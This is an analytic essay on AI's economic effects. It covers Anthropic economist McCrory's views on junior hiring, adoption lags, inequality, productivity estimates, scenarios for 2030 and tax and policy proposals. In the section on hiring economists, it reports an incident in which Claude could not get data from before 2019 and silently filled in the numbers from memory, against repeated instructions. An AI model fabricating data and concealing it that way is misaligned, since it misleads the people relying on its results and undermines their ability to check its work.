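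He did not mention Iscenko and Curto Millet, though the analysis of exposure and the business cycle he once gave Claude addresses a closely related question. He also cited a recent paper that blames remote work, probably one by Lambert and Schindler, who find that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

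### What McCrory tells beginners

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of Claude involved automation, such as delegating a whole task, and 12% involved collaboration or learning. McCrory was already cautious about the effects on workers. "There are likely to be some labor market implications as well," he told Fortune's Rogelberg (2025) in *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z’s worst fears about AI*, but he added that the report was not meant to predict them.

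The 77% is better understood as a share of use, because Anthropic sampled a million transcripts, not firms. Rogelberg describes it as a share of businesses. The transcripts came from software that sends requests to Claude directly. Companies set up such software largely to have tasks done without a person involved, so a high rate of automation is unsurprising. The figure shows that firms are willing to delegate whole tasks, but not how many of those tasks junior staff used to do.

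Even so, McCrory said on the podcast that young workers in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users expressed concern about losing their jobs at twice the rate of senior workers.

In the interview that Allwork.Space republished, McCrory advises students to be curious and adaptable and to start using AI, whether or not it is Anthropic's. He says they should find out where it fails and what they can contribute that it can't. He thinks they should still learn difficult skills, because doing something hard builds "cognitive endurance" that carries over to other kinds of work. Following this advice may help one applicant compete with another, but it doesn't create more openings.

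McCrory has changed how he hires economists. He used to have candidates download data and run the statistics during an assessment. Now he tests whether they can direct a model through a messy problem and judge what it produces. As an example of an error they need to catch, he described a time when Claude could not get data from before 2019 and, instead of reporting this, filled in the numbers from memory, even though he had repeatedly told it not to. A person needs some experience with such data to notice that the results look wrong.

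#### The research assistant

A model would displace Jason Furman's research assistant while augmenting Furman's own work. McCrory called this an example of the "uneven incidence" of AI's effects, according to The Harvard Crimson. McCrory has described his own work in similar terms, saying on the podcast that he could redirect Claude "in the same way I might redirect a graduate student".

The example also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's usage data. If Furman worked through an analysis with Claude, revising it as he went, Anthropic would record the conversation as augmentation and give it half weight in the exposure score. The record would not show that an assistant had lost a job. A high share of augmentation is therefore good news for the people using Claude, but it is little evidence of what happened to the people who used to help them.

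#### Hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has described a similar shift inside the company, telling the magazine Reason that it is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI and warns of* goes further than Clark's quoted words, which do not rule out junior hires.

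On *Odd Lots*, Clark called Anthropic's hiring pattern a "barbell". The company hires more senior people than before, and it often looks for people early in their careers who already know how to use AI. He said it still hires young people, though some teams take slightly fewer. For a new team on AI and the rule of law, he had planned to recruit both engineers and legal scholars, but he hired only the scholars, and no engineers of any age, because Claude could do enough of the engineering.

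McCrory and his colleagues reported in October that junior positions make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, which fits Clark's account. Anthropic has early access to its own models and staff who know them well, so one would expect the change to appear there first, and other companies may not follow at the same pace.

#### Who will train the next experts

Firms may eventually run short of experts if AI makes experienced people more valuable while reducing the work that gives beginners experience. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes this argument. It attributes today's productivity gains mainly to people who developed their judgment before AI existed, so the gains may not outlast those people's careers. Firms can save money by hiring people others have trained, but this stops working if they all do it. On the podcast, Clark called it a real question how to maintain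 as much early-career hiring as in the past.

Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School told Rogelberg that companies will still need young people to learn the business, even if AI does much of what they used to do. He expects jobs to become more like apprenticeships, with lower pay in return for experience. But in payroll data so far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure to AI and starting pay for young people, so employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners without paying the ones they hire any less.

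## How fast the gains spread and who gets them

In computer and mathematical jobs, theoretical exposure is 94% but observed exposure is only 33%. The gap surprised McCrory because people use Claude most for coding. In the interview that Allwork.Space republished, he explained that programmers use it heavily for a fairly small set of tasks. More requests to fix bugs hardly raise the share of the job that Claude covers.

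### Why use lags behind capability

McCrory's main explanation is that models need information that firms haven't given them. When companies build Claude into their own software, the most complex tasks need far more background material than simple ones. Much of that material sits in separate systems, behind technical or regulatory barriers, he said on *Odd Lots*, according to The Transcript Desk. Some of it exists only in people's heads. If a sales strategy depends on something only a colleague knows, a more powerful model won't help. Firms have to collect that knowledge, and workers have to be willing to share it. Joe Weisenthal pointed out that a firm's star dealmakers may prefer not to, since that knowledge may be all that keeps them employed.

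McCrory compares AI to electricity. Factories first added electricity to their existing floors, which helped somewhat. The large gains came when they supplied power directly to each point in production that needed it. Jack Clark made a similar comparison on the podcast, but credited the gains to new factories designed around electricity. McCrory said he doesn't know whether large firms will reorganize fast enough or lose out to new ones.

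Reorganizing costs money before it brings gains, so productivity may stall or dip first, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Jason Furman offered himself as an example at the Harvard forum in September, according to 赵's Chinese account. He felt as if he had written 900,000 lines of code in six months. He said the code would make him more efficient for the rest of his life, but he had little else to show for the time.

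Nobody knows how long the delay will last. McCrory said at Harvard that, according to some research, earlier general-purpose technologies took about 50 years to spread, and that AI is spreading much faster. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) estimated that US states would reach roughly equal use of Claude per person in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five. The gap between countries grew, with the top 20 accounting for 48% of use adjusted for population, up from 45%.

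The electricity comparison explains a delay, but it gives no reason to expect a small effect, since the biggest changes from electricity came last. The wait may also be shorter for AI, because Claude can write some of the software that a firm needs to reorganize its data, while an electric motor could not help redesign a factory.

### What practice is worth

If AI takes skill to use, the people who start early may benefit most. For the March report, McCrory and his colleagues compared people who had opened a Claude account at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, a relative difference of 10%.

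Experienced users might simply bring easier tasks, so the researchers compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as valuing a particular company. The difference shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 when they also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

None of these controls measures how capable people were before they opened an account. A trained analyst and a novice may both ask for a valuation, and the analyst may have signed up sooner. People who got poor results and gave up are also missing from the experienced group, which makes that group look better. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, so a conversation could count as a success despite a mistake that neither Claude nor the user caught. Following the same people from their first week would show much more clearly whether they improve.

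McCrory drew a firmer conclusion in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, saying the analysis shows that "you can develop skills" that get more value out of a language model. That is plausible, and the report says its results are consistent with learning by doing, but it also says they may reflect who signed up early. The Axios reporters went further and described a skills gap "hardening into a class gap in real time". A difference of 3 to 5 points in success is weak evidence of a class gap, unless it keeps growing or leads to higher pay.

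### Whether AI widens inequality

At Harvard, McCrory instead based his prediction of wider inequality on who adopts AI. It is "primarily adopted by higher-paid, higher-skilled people", he said, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Anthropic's usage data mostly support McCrory on adoption. People in occupations whose tasks appear on Claude's website earn more than the US average. The average wage attached to those tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026 as use broadened. This was largely because more people asked about sports results or the weather and programmers moved their work to other Anthropic products, so the drop doesn't show that lower-paid workers are catching up in using Claude at work.

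The best-known evidence on the other side is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Novices became 34% more productive, while the most experienced agents gained almost nothing, because the assistant passed on to beginners what the best agents already did. To use invented numbers, if a beginner solved two problems an hour and a veteran three, the assistant would raise the beginner to nearly 2.7 and close most of the gap.

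Both findings can be true. The call center study compares people in the same job whose employer gave them the same tool, while McCrory compares people across the whole economy who mostly chose to use AI. AI could narrow the gap between two support agents while widening the gap between them and lawyers and programmers, who already earn more. The study also measured output among people who had jobs. A firm whose beginners work a third faster may hire fewer of them, and customer service is one of the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen.

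McCrory's expectation is therefore reasonable for now, but he infers it from who uses AI and has not shown that AI is causing pay to diverge.

### The estimate of 1.8 points

McCrory's best-known figure for the whole economy comes from the 2025 paper he wrote with Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic published. They had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take a professional without AI and how long they took with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

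They added up these savings using Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It says that a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises the total in proportion to that part's size:

*total gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of the wage bill) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)*

A task that takes a fifth as long scores ln(5), or about 1.6, and a task that never appears in the conversations scores zero. If tasks scoring 1.6 made up 11% of the national wage bill, a share chosen here to match the published result, the total would be 0.11 × 1.6, or about 0.18. Spread over ten years, that would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, doubling the recent rate.

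The result depends on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, its estimates tracked the real durations almost as well as the developers' own did (rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). But Claude can't see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends, and controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56% down to a net loss of time. Tamkin and McCrory also assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would never improve. The 1.8 figure would be too high if adoption were slower and too low if the models improved.

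Anthropic later lowered the figure to allow for failed tasks. Its January 2026 estimates were 1.2 points based on conversations on Claude's website and 1.0 based on the harder tasks that businesses send through their own software, according to SaaStr's *5 key takeaways from Anthropic's latest Economic Index*. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure* rounds up these reductions of 33% and 44%. Even one extra point would return productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026).

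McCrory nevertheless gave the 1.8 figure on *Odd Lots* in June and again at Harvard in September. One defense is that the failure rates come from November 2025, and newer models probably fail less. But in a September 2026 paper, he and his co-authors made a much larger reduction. They set the present gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45 on the same logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the 1.6 that he and Tamkin had estimated, because that is closer to what field trials and leading firms report. If the rest of the original calculation stayed the same, a quarter of the gain would mean less than half a point of extra growth a year.

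### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's scenario report by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and does not call them predictions. Its model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, which are open to AI, and those in all other occupations, which are not. Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, and they employ 62% of workers.

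The model starts from the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. In mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, based on observed exposure, and people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how far the 14% and the one-tenth rise by the start of 2030, and in how AI affects the work it is used for.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
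|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
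| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, their total earnings are the same as they would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Keeping cognitive workers' incomes at their no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

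These results complicate what McCrory said at Harvard. Cognitive workers earn more than others today, so the gap would narrow if their pay fell while pay for electricians and nursing aides rose by a third. AI could first help well-paid users and later replace much of their work, which is consistent with the March report's point that early adopters may be both the most helped and the most exposed. In every scenario, though, income shifts from workers to owners of capital.

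Unemployment in the model depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive workers' pay moves half of the remaining way each year toward the level at which everyone could find work. This produces 17.9% unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario. If pay adjusted immediately, their unemployment would be 2.6%, but their pay would fall by more than 42%. Office workers could therefore be severely harmed while the unemployment rate, McCrory's preferred measure, barely changed.

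The model leaves out recessions, robots and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and put others out of work. It also treats all workers in a group as identical, so it can't show whether entry-level workers lose more than senior ones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment.

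The model is good at showing how much depends on adoption. Korinek told Michigan Public that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026). Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's calm figures are compatible with any of them.

### Steering, taxes and the June framework

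In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), McCrory says the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that "we have agency" over which one comes about. One option would be to steer AI toward complementing workers, which economists call directed technical change. McCrory isn't sure that Anthropic can do this. One obstacle is that customers who want to automate a job can buy a rival's model. Another is that the same model can help one person and displace another, as with Furman's research assistant.

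The alternative is to let AI develop and share the proceeds. McCrory said at Harvard that the United States relies heavily on taxing labor, and that if labor's share of income falls, the government should consider other taxes, such as one on consumption. A consumption tax also falls on people who live on profits, when they spend them.

At hypothetical tax rates of 25% on labor income and 10% on capital income, the government would collect 19% of GDP with today's 60–40 split between labor and capital, and just under 17% with the extreme scenario's split. Because the economy would be a third larger in that scenario, the government would still collect about $22 for every $19 it would collect without AI. The extra money could support displaced workers, but total tax revenue would grow more slowly than the economy just as the need for support was rising.

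McCrory and Amodei have both discussed a token tax, named after the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. Amodei described his version to Axios in May 2025. Each time a company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government to redistribute. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. The reporters wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expects. At 3%, raising $1 trillion in a year would require $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly the size of the US economy, so the tax could raise trillions only over many years or at a higher rate.

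According to 赵, McCrory likened a token tax to taxes on carbon or tobacco, which discourage people from harming others. Here the harm would be firms automating more than is good for society. Such a tax works by reducing AI use, whereas Amodei's raises more money the more people use AI, and a rate of 3% would probably deter few firms. A simple tax on tokens would also fall equally on a company replacing its support staff and a nurse drafting discharge instructions. To tax only the harmful use, the government would have to tell the two apart.

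Neither version is settled Anthropic policy. Anthropic (2026) arranged its June policy framework in three tiers by unemployment rate:

- **About 5%:** investment accounts that give every American a stake in AI's growth, temporary top-ups for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs (wage insurance), tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, and grants for training.
- **About 10%:** longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments to people who have exhausted them, and rules or incentives to slow displacement, which would apply to all firms.
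- **Above historical peaks:** long-term income support and new taxes. Candidates include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. A universal basic income is among the ways to distribute the money.

Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the highest tier, so both men's tax ideas remain options for further research. It also acknowledges that the evidence for some of the earlier measures is weak. Wage insurance worked well in a US study but less well in Canada and Germany, and the investment accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

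Using unemployment as the main trigger is a weakness. In the substantial scenario, labor's share of income falls by four points in four years, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment reaches only 4.6%, below the lowest tier. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share, but it doesn't specify what change in any of them should prompt action.

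The framework also offers little early help to the group McCrory considers most at risk. Wage insurance requires a previous job, and retention credits protect current employees. Young adults entering the workforce would be among the first to receive investment accounts and could use the training programs. But income support for people who can't find a first job appears only in the second tier, when unemployment is about 10%.
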